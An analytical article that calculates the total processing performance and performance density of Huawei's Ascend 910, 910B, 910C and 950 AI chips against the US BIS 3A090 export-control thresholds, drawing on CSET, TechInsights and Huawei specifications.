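# Rating Huawei Ascend and Other Chinese AI Chips Against US Performance Thresholds

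## The US performance thresholds and the Chinese chips rated against them

The United States restricts exports of AI chips, processors built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models, based on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures the most arithmetic a chip can do per second, and performance density is TPP divided by an area of silicon. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and applies the export rules, sets thresholds for both in entry 3A090 of its control list. A company generally needs a license to send a data-center chip that meets them to China. Analysts calculate the same two numbers for chips designed by Chinese companies, especially Huawei's Ascend chips.

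BIS first set performance thresholds for AI chips in October 2022. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) replaced the original criteria with two simpler paragraphs, a and b. The definitions below come from a later version of the entry, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued as part of a rule on the checks that chip manufacturers must make on their customers.

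### Dies, packages, memory and peak throughput

A manufacturer prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Dies for AI chips are large. The compute die of Huawei's first Ascend 910 measures 31.25 by 14.6 millimeters, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calculated that about 120 fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer.

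The package is the housing that holds one or more dies and connects them to each other and to the circuit board. Data sheets give performance for the whole package, which is what buyers call an AI chip. The company that prints the wafer, called a foundry or front-end fabricator, often leaves packaging to another firm.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the logic die, which does the computing. Arithmetic units do nothing while they wait for data, so how fast memory delivers it, in gigabytes per second (GB/s), limits how much of a chip's arithmetic a program can use. Most versions of Huawei's 910B have four stacks that together hold 64 gigabytes and deliver 1,600 GB/s. Under paragraph c of 3A090, BIS also controls HBM sold on its own if it delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter of its package.

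Peak throughput is the number of operations a chip can do in one clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. The usual unit is the teraflops (TFLOPS), a trillion floating-point operations per second. For whole-number arithmetic the unit is TOPS, a trillion operations per second. The figure assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle, so real programs fall short of it.

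Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats that use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Fewer bits make each number less exact but usually allow more operations per second, so a throughput figure means little unless the precision is stated.

### Total processing performance

BIS builds TPP from a single step, the multiply-accumulate computation D = A × B + C, of which matrix multiplication almost entirely consists. The formula is:

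TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes a factor of 2 because chipmakers conventionally count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Twice MacTOPS therefore normally equals the TFLOPS or TOPS figure on a data sheet, so anyone rating a chip can multiply that figure directly by the number of bits. For the Nvidia H100, a US chip often used as a yardstick, CSET gives a peak of 989.5 TFLOPS at FP16, which produces a rating of about 15,832 (989.5 × 16).

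The technical notes to 3A090 settle several points that could otherwise lead two people to rate the same chip differently. Bit length means the length of the largest input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the products into a 32-bit total counts as a 16-bit chip. If a chip works at several precisions, it is rated by its highest TPP. On many chips, halving the bit length doubles the throughput, so TPP stays the same, but a chip with unusually fast low-precision circuits can have a higher TPP at FP8 or FP4 than at FP16. An analyst who knows only the FP16 figure may then rate the chip too low.

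Some chips exploit sparsity by skipping certain zeros in a matrix, and their makers advertise higher throughput on that basis. Under another note, BIS counts only dense operations, which do not skip zeros. It also adds up the TPP of all processing units on the integrated circuit.

BIS takes the peak rate to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, so calculating TPP does not require a laboratory test. This is convenient for American exporters, but outsiders rating a Chinese chip need to find the manufacturer's documents and know which operations it chose to count.

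### Performance density and the lines

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimeters. BIS counts the full area of every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors, including parts that do no AI arithmetic, such as on-chip memory. In a non-planar transistor, the current-carrying channel is not flat in the silicon surface; in the most common design, it stands up as a thin fin. BIS excludes the memory dies in the HBM stacks and any logic die made on an older, planar process. A rater therefore has to know the process behind each die as well as its size.

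The lines in 3A090, and the limits that BIS added in January 2026 for exports to China, are these:

| Provision | TPP | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first route | 4,800 or more | None |
| 3A090.a, second route | 1,600 or more | Performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first route | 2,400 or more, under 4,800 | Performance density of 1.6 or more, under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second route | 1,600 or more | Performance density of 3.2 or more, under 5.92 |
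| Case-by-case review for China and Macau | Under 21,000 | Total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s |

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a regardless of die area. BIS gives the example of a chip that reaches 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits or 600 TOPS at 8 bits, either of which gives exactly 4,800. Below 4,800, classification also depends on performance density, so spreading the same performance over more silicon can lower it. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an applicable die area of 405 square millimeters or less has a density above 5.92 and falls under 3A090.a. With a larger area, up to 1,500 square millimeters, it falls under 3A090.b, and beyond that it falls under neither. Below a TPP of 1,600, neither paragraph applies at any density.

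BIS makes one exception based on purpose, for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor market for data centers. Paragraphs a and b do not cover these chips. The exception helps little in rating Ascend 910 chips, which are in data centers across China.

The last row of the table gives ceilings from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), whereas the 3A090 thresholds mark where control begins. Subject to certain conditions, a controlled chip below both ceilings can get an individual review instead of a presumed refusal. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The rule expressly uses 3A090's definition of TPP, so one calculation serves for both tests. Memory bandwidth has to be found separately because neither TPP nor performance density reflects it.

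The values in the table appear to have been current in December 2026, since the published summaries of later rules show no change to them. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a deadline in the note to 3A090 that concerns foundries. A larger change, a TPP threshold for remote access, took effect on November 19, 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company now needs a license to supply a data center, anywhere in the world, that it knows will give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, or about 758 H100s. BIS's summary of the rule lists no new TPP or density threshold for individual chips, and neither does the list of changes in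 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) or Holland & Knight's December 1 account, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The Ascend chips and their makers

HiSilicon, a wholly owned subsidiary of Huawei, designs the Ascend chips, though most writers name only Huawei. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made the first generation, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a foundry in mainland China, took over when US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC.

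Huawei released the Ascend 910 in 2019. TSMC made it on a 7-nanometer process, which is the name of a generation of manufacturing technology, not the size of any part. The fastest version reaches 320 TFLOPS at FP16, close to the 312 TFLOPS of Nvidia's A100, which came out the following year. In 2020 BIS applied its foreign direct product rule to Huawei. The rule extends US license requirements to goods made abroad with American technology, and it effectively barred foreign foundries from making Huawei's designs.

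The second generation, the 910B, first appears in technical documents from October 2022, and CSET thinks it unlikely that Huawei marketed it to outside customers before early 2023. Based on press reports and other outside sources, CSET says SMIC manufactured the chip using its own 7-nanometer process. The 910B has 20 to 25 active AI cores, down from 30 to 32 in its predecessor. Each core is a block of circuitry that contains a matrix unit and one or more vector units, which handle simpler arithmetic. Huawei partly compensated for the reduction with a higher clock speed and a second vector unit in each core. The fastest version has an official peak of 400 TFLOPS at FP16.

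The name "910B" covers at least four models, the 910B1 to the 910B4, which differ in active cores, clock speed and memory. Their peak performance ranges from 280 to 400 TFLOPS, on both sides of the 300 TFLOPS needed to meet the 4,800 threshold at 16 bits, so a rating is incomplete unless it names the model.

The names are also easy to confuse. Huawei sold the first-generation 910 in five models, which CSET lists as the 910 A, 910 A Pro, 910 A Premium, 910 B and 910 B Pro. The "910 B", with a space, is a first-generation chip made by TSMC, while the "910B" is a later product made by SMIC. CSET cites the March 2022 specifications of a Chinese server, which was offered with the 910 A, 910 B or 910 B Pro. Anyone who mistook this 910 B for the later chip would conclude that SMIC's version was on sale at least half a year before it first appeared in documents, and would assign the server's chip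 the wrong manufacturer, core count and peak performance.

The early documents on the 910C are a poor basis for rating it. They first specified 50 cores for the top model, twice the number in the 910B, and later versions reduced this to 24. CSET inferred that Huawei had meant to double the 910B's performance and had given up, possibly because of manufacturing problems. But the 910C that Huawei eventually put on the market combines two dies in one package. Huawei's next generation, the 950, comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT.

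### Why rate a chip that the United States does not export

The most practical reason concerns foundries. A foundry outside the United States that uses American equipment may need a US license to make a chip for a Chinese customer, and whether it does can depend on the chip's TPP and performance density. The foundry may not know these numbers, though the customer does. In 2023 BIS gave foundries a rough warning sign to look for, a design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. By January 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds, and that customers might misstate performance without the foundry easily detecting it. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and performance is hard to work out even from the file.

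A customer can also order a die that seems unremarkable by itself and have another company build it into a package that exceeds the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore uses two criteria that manufacturers can check themselves, the process generation and the number of transistors in the final package. It now presumes that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a until the foundry or packager has acceptable evidence to the contrary. A foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying its process's transistors per square millimeter by the area of the die. The count is a fairly crude substitute for a rating, since two chips with equal transistor counts can differ a good deal in TPP.

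Ratings also measure how far behind Chinese chips are. CSET tracks more than 180 AI chip products from over 30 Chinese organizations because it considers progress in domestic design and manufacture an important indicator of whether the export controls are effective. It mostly compares chips by FP16 throughput, which ranks them in the same order as TPP if each chip's TPP is highest at 16 bits. This is less likely to be true as newer chips add FP8 and FP4.

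The third use is in arguments about what American companies may sell to China. Refusing to license the H200 withholds little from Chinese buyers if Huawei can supply something close to it, but selling it gives them computing power they could not get at home if Huawei's chips are far weaker. The comparison also has some basis in BIS's controls on supercomputers and advanced chip production, under which one ground for case-by-case review of a license application is that a foreign-made item outside the license requirements performs the same function. People can use TPP to argue over whether an Ascend chip meets that test, though two chips with the same TPP can differ in memory, software and how many their makers can supply.

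## Working out the total processing performance of Ascend chips

To reconstruct the Ascend 910 and 910B, CSET collected technical documentation for both generations and for more than 20 server products that contain the chips. A rater takes the number of active cores and the clock speed from such documents, then works out how many operations one core completes per cycle. Multiplying these three numbers gives the chip's peak throughput. If this matches the peak that Huawei advertises, the rater multiplies it by the bit length to get TPP.

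BIS would accept the advertised peak, but reconstructing it shows which operations Huawei counted and reveals figures that cannot all belong to the same chip.

According to the chip analysis firm TechInsights, the first Ascend 910 has 32 cores, each with 4,096 units that can do one FP16 multiply-accumulate step per cycle at 1.0 GHz. Each step counts as two operations, so the peak is 32 × 4,096 × 2 × 1.0 billion operations per second, or about 262 TFLOPS. Multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of 4,194. In INT8, an 8-bit whole-number format, the same units can do two steps per cycle, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same. This 1.0 GHz version is below the 4,800 threshold, but the fastest model of the generation, at 320 TFLOPS, has a TPP of 5,120 and is above it.

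### CSET's formula and the 910B models

For the second generation, CSET used this equation:

Peak in TFLOPS = 8,704 × active cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

The 8,704 is the number of operations one core does per cycle, and it fits the core design that Huawei presented at the Hot Chips conference in 2019. The slides show a matrix unit, which Huawei calls a cube, with 4,096 FP16 multiply-accumulate circuits, enough for 8,192 operations per cycle. They also show a vector unit 2,048 bits wide, which holds 128 numbers of 16 bits each and does 256 operations per cycle if it multiplies and adds on each number. A 910B core has one matrix unit and two vector units, which gives 8,192 + 256 + 256 = 8,704.

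The 910B3 has 20 active cores, and CSET thinks it runs at 1.8 GHz. The formula gives 313.3 TFLOPS, and Huawei's figure is 313. Multiplying Huawei's figure by 16 bits gives a TPP of 5,008, about 4 percent above the threshold.

CSET had to correct Huawei's documents to get this result. They list a clock speed of 1.65 GHz for the 910B3, which would give it the same core count, architecture and clock speed as the 910B4. But Huawei lists 313 TFLOPS for the 910B3 and 280 for the 910B4, and chips with identical inputs must have the same theoretical peak. When CSET used 1.8 GHz, the clock speed of the 910B2, the formula gave 313 TFLOPS, so CSET concluded that 1.65 was a mistake. The listed clock speed would have given 287 TFLOPS and a TPP of about 4,596, which would have wrongly put the chip below the 4,800 threshold.

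For the 910B4, the calculated performance matches Huawei's figure less closely. Some documents put the chip's clock speed at 1.5 GHz and others at 1.65 GHz, which with 20 cores give 261 and 287 TFLOPS. CSET prefers the higher speed because 287 is closer to Huawei's 280, though a result of 280 would require about 1.61 GHz. The chip's TPP is below 4,800 whether it is based on Huawei's figure (4,480) or the higher calculated one (4,596).

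At the top of the range, the original 910B1 has 25 active cores and a peak of 400 TFLOPS, for a TPP of 6,400. CSET believes that Huawei later reduced this model to 24 cores, but found no official peak for that version. If the clock speed stayed the same, the peak would be 384 TFLOPS and the TPP 6,144. The 910B2 also exceeds the threshold, since at 1.8 GHz any core count from 20 to 25 gives a TPP between about 5,013 and 6,267.

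This kind of check is limited because every input comes from Huawei. It can catch an error in one document, but it would miss figures that were inflated consistently. Evidence against inflation has to come from running programs on the chips.

### What changed between 320 and 400 TFLOPS

CSET also used the reconstruction to estimate how much the 910B had improved. The best model's stated peak is 80 TFLOPS higher than that of the best first-generation chip. CSET attributes half of that gain to a higher clock speed, a quarter to the second vector unit in each core, and a quarter to a change in what Huawei counts. Huawei counted only matrix unit operations for the first generation, but included vector unit operations for the 910B. CSET calculates that the older chip would have a peak of 340 TFLOPS under the newer method, so the real gain is 60 TFLOPS.

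The two kinds of unit are added together because they can work at the same time, as the first chip's designers explained in a paper that CSET cites. CSET suggests that Huawei left the vector units out of the earlier figure because machine-learning software could not access them directly. In the 910B, the software can access them directly.

The two quarters that involve vector units look too large, however. In CSET's formula, the two vector units supply 512 of the 8,704 operations, or just under 6 percent. That is about 24 of the 910B1's 400 TFLOPS, but CSET assigns 40 to the extra unit and the accounting change together. The figure of 340 equals 320 multiplied by 8,704 and divided by 8,192, which counts two vector units for the old core when it has only one. If that unit had the width shown on Huawei's slides, the first generation would reach 330 TFLOPS. The accounting change would then add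 about 10 TFLOPS and the real improvement about 70.

The share for clock speed also includes a loss from the 910B's fewer active cores. If the 320-TFLOPS model has 32 cores, it runs at about 1.22 GHz. The 910B1 needs about 1.84 GHz to reach 400 TFLOPS with 25 cores. Huawei therefore had to raise the clock speed by roughly half to raise the advertised peak by a quarter.

### Whether vector units count toward TPP

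The 6 percent difference matters mainly because the 910B3 is so close to the threshold. Counting only its matrix units gives 8,192 × 20 × 1.8 ÷ 1,000, or 295 TFLOPS, and lowers the TPP from 5,008 to about 4,719. The chip would then no longer meet the first criterion for 3A090.a, and its classification would depend on performance density.

The legal definition favors including the vector units. BIS counts all processing units on the circuit, and a vector unit can also do the multiply-accumulate step, one pair of numbers at a time. BIS also goes by Huawei's highest claim for the 910B, which includes the vector units. With them included, the 910B3 has a TPP of 5,008.

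One practical argument for leaving out the vector units is that AI programs use them mostly for the simpler steps between matrix multiplications, so vector and matrix units are seldom both doing multiply-accumulate steps. The usual H100 figure of 989.5 TFLOPS also covers only that chip's matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Including vector units in the Ascend figures therefore makes the chips look slightly better in a comparison with the H100, even if those figures are the right ones for classification. With or without vector units, the 910B4 has a TPP below 4,800 and the 400-TFLOPS 910B1 has one above it, since its matrix units alone give it about 6,024.

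### Three figures for the 910C

Published figures for the 910C range from about 752 to 800 TFLOPS at FP16. All of them put the chip far above the threshold, but the difference affects any estimate of China's total computing power that multiplies a per-chip rating by the number of chips.

The lowest figure has the best support. It follows from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on a Huawei system that links 384 of these chips. The paper calls the chip only "Ascend 910", which is also the name of the 2019 product, but it describes a package with two identical compute dies. It reports that each chip processes 5,655 tokens (pieces of text) per second while reading prompts, or 3.76 tokens per second for every TFLOPS of peak throughput. Dividing the first number by the second gives a peak of 1,504 TFLOPS.

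The figure of 1,504 must be for 8-bit operations, because the model in the tests ran in INT8 and the same division for the H100 in the same table gives about 1,977, close to twice that chip's FP16 peak. Halving 1,504 gives 752 TFLOPS at FP16, and the TPP is 12,032 at either precision.

The core counts support the same figure. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, each die has 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores, the same one-to-two ratio as in the 910B. If the dies run at 1.8 GHz, CSET's formula gives 376 TFLOPS per die and 752 for the package. The clock speed is an assumption, but the wrong speed would be unlikely to produce exactly the number implied by the test results.

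The middle figure, about 780 TFLOPS, probably comes from dividing a system total by the number of chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the full 384-chip system at 300 PFLOPS of dense BF16, a 16-bit format that the chip processes at the same rate as FP16. That is 781 TFLOPS per chip, which gives a TPP of 12,500. But 384 chips at 752 TFLOPS each total 289 PFLOPS, which could be rounded to 300, so the extra 29 TFLOPS per chip may just be the result of rounding.

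The highest figure for the 910C comes from press reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, which gives "up to 800 TFLOPS", for a TPP of 12,800. The simplest way to get this number is to double the 400 TFLOPS of the best 910B. xpu.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void* describes the 910C as essentially two 910Bs in one package. But to reach 800 TFLOPS at 1.84 GHz, the package would need about 50 active cores, and the CloudMatrix384 chips have 48.

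xpu.pub also shows how unreliable ratios can be as a source. It repeats reports that the 910C is 60 percent as fast as an H100 and considers this consistent with the two chips' peak BF16 throughput. Sixty percent of 989.5 is only 594 TFLOPS, well below all three published figures. A rater who worked backward from that ratio would get a TPP of about 9,500.

In CSET's earlier account, Huawei planned a 50-core 910C and then cut it to 24 cores, the same as the revised 910B1. The 910C is now known to have two dies of 24 cores each, so the later documents may have listed the cores of only one die. The CloudMatrix384 tests give some support for this, because their software treats each die as a separate worker, so a group of 160 chips appears as 320. If this is right, Huawei cut the design only from 50 cores to 48 and kept the planned doubling of performance. CSET's inference was reasonable when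 the documents were the only evidence, but applying it to the chip Huawei sells would give 376 TFLOPS and a TPP of 6,016, half the true rating.

### The 950 as announced and as sold

Huawei's September 2025 roadmap lists both versions of the Ascend 950 with a peak of 1 PFLOPS at FP8 and 2 PFLOPS at FP4. Either figure gives a TPP of 8,000. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, uses these values in its analysis of Huawei's output.

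The first product, the Atlas 350 accelerator card with a 950PR, went on sale in March 2026 and fell short of the roadmap figures. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reports 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4, which corresponds to a TPP of 6,240 and is 22 percent below the roadmap. The card has 112 gigabytes of memory instead of 128. The market research firm TrendForce, citing the Chinese site Mydrivers, gives its memory bandwidth as 1.4 terabytes per second instead of 1.6.

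Specifications for the 950DT followed later in 2026, and they vary by product. Huawei lists the Atlas 650E, a server with eight of the chips, at 12.48 PFLOPS at FP4, 6.43 at FP8 and 3.40 at FP16. In the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, Huawei puts 64 of them in a cabinet and lists 114.1, 58.8 and 31.1 PFLOPS. Dividing by the number of chips gives:

| Product | Precision | TFLOPS per chip | TPP |
|---|---|---:|---:|
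| Atlas 650E | FP4 | 1,560 | 6,240 |
| Atlas 650E | FP8 | 804 | 6,430 |
| Atlas 650E | FP16 | 425 | 6,800 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | FP4 | 1,783 | 7,131 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | FP8 | 919 | 7,350 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | FP16 | 486 | 7,775 |

The 950DT in the Atlas 650E has its highest TPP at FP16, the precision with the lowest throughput, so its rating is 6,800. The Atlas 350 has the same peak throughput, including 425 TFLOPS at FP16, and therefore the same rating. The 6,240 derived from the Atlas 350's headline FP4 figure is about 8 percent too low.

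Vector units again seem to be the cause. If the matrix units double their throughput whenever the bit length halves, and Huawei adds the same vector throughput at every precision, then the difference between the Atlas 650E's FP8 and FP16 totals is the matrix throughput at FP16, 3.03 PFLOPS. The vector units account for the remaining 0.37 PFLOPS of the FP16 total. On these assumptions, the FP4 total should be 4 × 3.03 + 0.37 = 12.49 PFLOPS, and Huawei lists 12.48. The SuperPoD figures fit equally well. Without the vector units, the chip in the Atlas 650E would have a TPP of about 6,060 at all three precisions, still well above 4,800.

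The gap between the roadmap and the products comes largely from the number of active cores. Huawei lists the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 matrix cores and the 950PR with 32 or 28. It rates the 36-core version at 2,007 TFLOPS at FP4, 1,034 at FP8 and 547 at FP16, which gives a TPP of 8,752. The roadmap therefore described the version with the most active cores, in round numbers. The per-chip figures in the SuperPoD match the 32-core version, and those in the Atlas 650E and Atlas 350 match the 28-core one.

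An equation like CSET's fits all three versions. If each core performs 9,216 operations per cycle at 1.65 GHz, chips with 28, 32 and 36 cores reach 426, 487 and 547 TFLOPS at FP16, within about 1 TFLOPS of Huawei's figures. The 9,216 would be the familiar 8,192 for the matrix unit plus 1,024 for two vector units, each twice as fast as a vector unit in the 910B. This is a reconstruction from the published totals, but the fit suggests that they are dense figures, since reaching them requires no more arithmetic circuits per core than the older chips had.

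The roadmap value of 8,000 is therefore 18 percent too high for the 28-core chips and 9 percent too low for the 36-core version. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory, as do the chips in Huawei's SuperPoD and server, but rates them at the full roadmap throughput. Its figure would be about 3 percent too high for the SuperPoD chips and 18 percent too high for the server chips.

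Even the highest-performing version of the 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C because Huawei gave it smaller compute dies. Its extra speed at FP4 does not raise its TPP, which is speed multiplied by bit length. Later chips on the roadmap would make up the loss. Tom's Hardware lists 2 PFLOPS at FP8 for the Ascend 960 and 4 PFLOPS for the 970, which correspond to TPPs of 16,000 and 32,000. Both figures are targets, and given the 950's record, it seems better to wait for product specifications before using them as ratings.

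### TPP values and common errors

The table uses FP16 figures where they exist, because they give the highest TPP for the 950 and the same TPP as INT8 for the 910 family. The 910B values are Huawei's own peak figures, as reported by CSET.

| Chip | Source | Peak (TFLOPS) | Precision | TPP |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Ascend 910, 1.0 GHz | Calculated from TechInsights | 262 | FP16 | 4,194 |
| Ascend 910, fastest model | CSET | 320 | FP16 | 5,120 |
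| 910B4 | CSET | 280 | FP16 | 4,480 |
| 910B3 | CSET | 313 | FP16 | 5,008 |
| 910B1, 25 cores | CSET | 400 | FP16 | 6,400 |
| 910C | Calculated from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* | 752 | FP16 | 12,032 |
| 910C | Calculated from Patel and colleagues | 781 | BF16 | 12,500 |
| 910C | Tom's Hardware | 800 | FP16 | 12,800 |
| 950PR and 950DT, roadmap | Tom's Hardware | 2,000 | FP4 | 8,000 |
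| 950PR, Atlas 350 headline figure | Tom's Hardware | 1,560 | FP4 | 6,240 |
| 950DT, Atlas 650E | Huawei | 425 | FP16 | 6,800 |
| 950DT, Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Huawei | 486 | FP16 | 7,775 |
| 950DT, 36 cores | Huawei's specifications | 547 | FP16 | 8,752 |
| 960, roadmap | Tom's Hardware | 2,000 | FP8 | 16,000 |
| 970, roadmap | Tom's Hardware | 4,000 | FP8 | 32,000 |

Using a sparse figure is one of several mistakes that can produce a different TPP from the same documents. Nvidia's sparse FP16 peak for the H100 is twice the dense peak, so using it would raise the chip's TPP from about 15,832 to 31,664 and make every Ascend chip look half as powerful by comparison.

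Confusing the die with the package also changes a rating by a factor of two. This mistake is easy to make with the 910C because the CloudMatrix384 paper lists overall speed per chip in its tables but reports tests of individual operations, such as matrix multiplication, per die.

Mixing precisions can cause a larger error. Multiplying the 950's FP8 peak by 16 bits instead of 8 would give a TPP of about 16,000, twice the correct figure. Comparing throughput across precisions is just as misleading. The 950's 2,000 TFLOPS is for 4-bit arithmetic and the 910C's 752 TFLOPS is for 16-bit, so these figures don't show that the 950 is more than twice as fast. When both chips work with 8-bit numbers, the 910C has the higher peak, 1,504 against 1,034.

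Totals for large systems need the same care, since companies tend to round them up. Huawei advertises up to 1 exaflops (1,000 PFLOPS) at FP8 for a SuperPoD of 1,024 chips, or 977 TFLOPS per chip, but the specifications for its 64-chip cabinet work out to 919 TFLOPS per chip.

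## Measuring die area and performance density

Performance density affects a chip's classification only if its TPP is at least 1,600 but below 4,800. Most Ascend chips are above that range, but the 910B4 and the 1.0 GHz version of the first 910 fall within it. Rating these two chips requires the area and manufacturing process of every logic die, which data sheets seldom list.

### How outsiders learn a die's area

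*DaVinci*, Huawei's Hot Chips presentation (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), gives the die areas for the first Ascend 910. It shows a photograph of the open package with a size for each of its eight dies or stacks. The compute die, called Vitruvian, measures 456 square millimeters. A second logic die, Nimbus, measures 168 square millimeters and handles input and output (I/O), the chip's connections to other processors and networks. The package also holds four memory stacks of 96 square millimeters each and two blank dies of 110 square millimeters each, included only for mechanical uniformity. These figures are probably sound, since the United States had no density threshold in 2019 that could have given Huawei a reason to misstate them.

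Even so, a rater can take the wrong area from the slides. One slide comparing "computing density" lists the 910 at 256 TFLOPS in 182.4 square millimeters. That area covers only the 32 AI cores, each 1.9 by 3 millimeters, which take up 40 percent of the compute die. Dividing the chip's TPP by that area gives a performance density of 22.5, whereas dividing by the full compute die gives 9.0. BIS counts the full die, which according to TechInsights also contains on-chip memory and 16 general-purpose processor cores.

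Without the designer's figures, a laboratory has to buy a product that contains the chip, open the package and measure the dies. It can also cut through the transistors and examine them under an electron microscope, which shows whether they have fins and how closely they are spaced. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers a 910 from an Atlas 300T card and identifies TSMC's N7+ process, which uses fin-shaped transistors. A professional teardown is the best evidence for a density rating because it can establish both the area and the process, but laboratories sell most of the results. TechInsights (2025) analyzed the 910B's package and die in 2024. By August 2025 it had finished its first analyses of the 910C, which it released to subscribers.

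The public die area figure for the 910B comes from an enthusiast who posts die photographs on X under the name Kurnalsalts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* gives the dimensions as 21.32 by 31.22 millimeters, or 665.61 square millimeters. A 1 percent error in a photograph's scale changes the area by about 2 percent. It can also be unclear where the circuit ends and the leftover strip from sawing the wafer begins, but taking 0.1 millimeters off each dimension lowers the area by less than 1 percent. The measurement is therefore accurate enough for most purposes, though not to two decimal places. A larger worry is that it comes from one person's work. Epoch AI also uses about 665 square millimeters, but may have taken the number from the same photographs.

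Estimates made without a physical chip can be far off. Before the photographs appeared, CSET calculated that removing six cores from the 910's compute die, with no other changes, would give an area of 422 square millimeters. The measured die is 58 percent larger. CSET offered its figure only as an illustration and pointed out that Huawei had also increased the shared on-chip memory from 32 to 192 megabytes. Using the 422 figure would give the 910B4 a performance density of 10.6 instead of 6.7.

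For the 910C, Epoch AI counts two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, the same size as the 910B's. Together they measure about 1,331 square millimeters. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* adds some support for the matching size. It reports that TSMC said the 910C's die was the same one analysts had examined in October 2024, and TechInsights studied the 910B that year.

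The area of the 950 is the least certain. Epoch AI puts it at two dies of about 400 square millimeters each but cites no measurement or teardown. If Huawei divides the 36 cores of the fastest version evenly between the dies, each core has about 22 square millimeters of silicon, compared with 27 in the 910B. The smaller area per core is plausible because the 950 uses a newer SMIC process, and a purported photograph of the 950PR shows what look like separate I/O dies beside the compute dies, which would leave more room for cores. If the compute die area is off by up to 10 percent either way, the performance density calculated from roadmap figures could range from 9.1 to 11.1.

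### Which I/O dies count

CSET leaves Nimbus out of its area for the first 910 because TSMC made that die on a mature 16-nanometer process. This was reasonable for estimating how many compute dies fit on a 7-nanometer wafer. A density calculation under 3A090 should include Nimbus, because the rule counts dies with non-planar transistors and TSMC's 16-nanometer transistors have fins. TechInsights says the process was likely 12 or 16 nanometers, but Nimbus counts either way because TSMC's 12-nanometer transistors also have fins.

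Including it raises the 910's applicable die area to 624 square millimeters. This lowers the fastest model's performance density from 11.2, based on the compute die alone, to 8.2, and the 1.0 GHz version's from 9.2 to 6.7. The 1.0 GHz version's TPP of 4,194 is too low for the first route into 3A090.a, but it qualifies by the second because its density is still above 5.92. Huawei's total of 1,228 square millimeters for everything in the package includes memory and blank silicon, which don't count. A rater who used that total would get a density of 3.4 and wrongly move the chip to 3A090.b.

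It is harder to establish whether the 910B has an I/O die. Tom's Hardware says the 910B, like the 910, has several dies in one package, but the photographs it discusses show only the compute die. Inferring the rest of a package from one die is risky. Tom's Hardware had earlier seen a photograph of a 910C compute die with what looked like an interface to an I/O die, and assumed that the package held one compute die and one I/O die. It corrected this in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which says the 910C has two compute dies and no I/O die.

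It seems more likely than not that Huawei moved the 910B's I/O circuits onto its compute die. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, each of the 910C's compute dies has its own network transceivers, the circuits that send and receive data. If the 910B uses the same die, it could connect to a network without a separate I/O die. The die's size is also consistent with this, since 665 square millimeters is slightly more than Vitruvian and Nimbus combined. But this is an inference from a related product, and examining the 910B's package would provide much better evidence.

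### Densities compared with the threshold

The table includes the Nimbus I/O die in the area of the first 910. For the other chips it counts only compute dies, so including any I/O die with non-planar transistors would lower the density shown.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Basis of area | Density | Above 5.92 by |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 910, 1.0 GHz | 4,194 | 624 | Huawei slides | 6.7 | 13% |
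| 910, fastest model | 5,120 | 624 | Huawei slides | 8.2 | 39% |
| 910B4 | 4,480 | 666 | Die photographs | 6.7 | 14% |
| 910B3 | 5,008 | 666 | Die photographs | 7.5 | 27% |
| 910B1, 25 cores | 6,400 | 666 | Die photographs | 9.6 | 62% |
| 910C | 12,032–12,800 | 1,331 | Two dies of the 910B's size | 9.0–9.6 | 53–62% |
| 950, roadmap | 8,000 | 800 | Estimate | 10.0 | 69% |
| 950, 28 cores | 6,800 | 800 | Estimate | 8.5 | 44% |
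| 950DT, 36 cores | 8,752 | 800 | Estimate | 10.9 | 85% |

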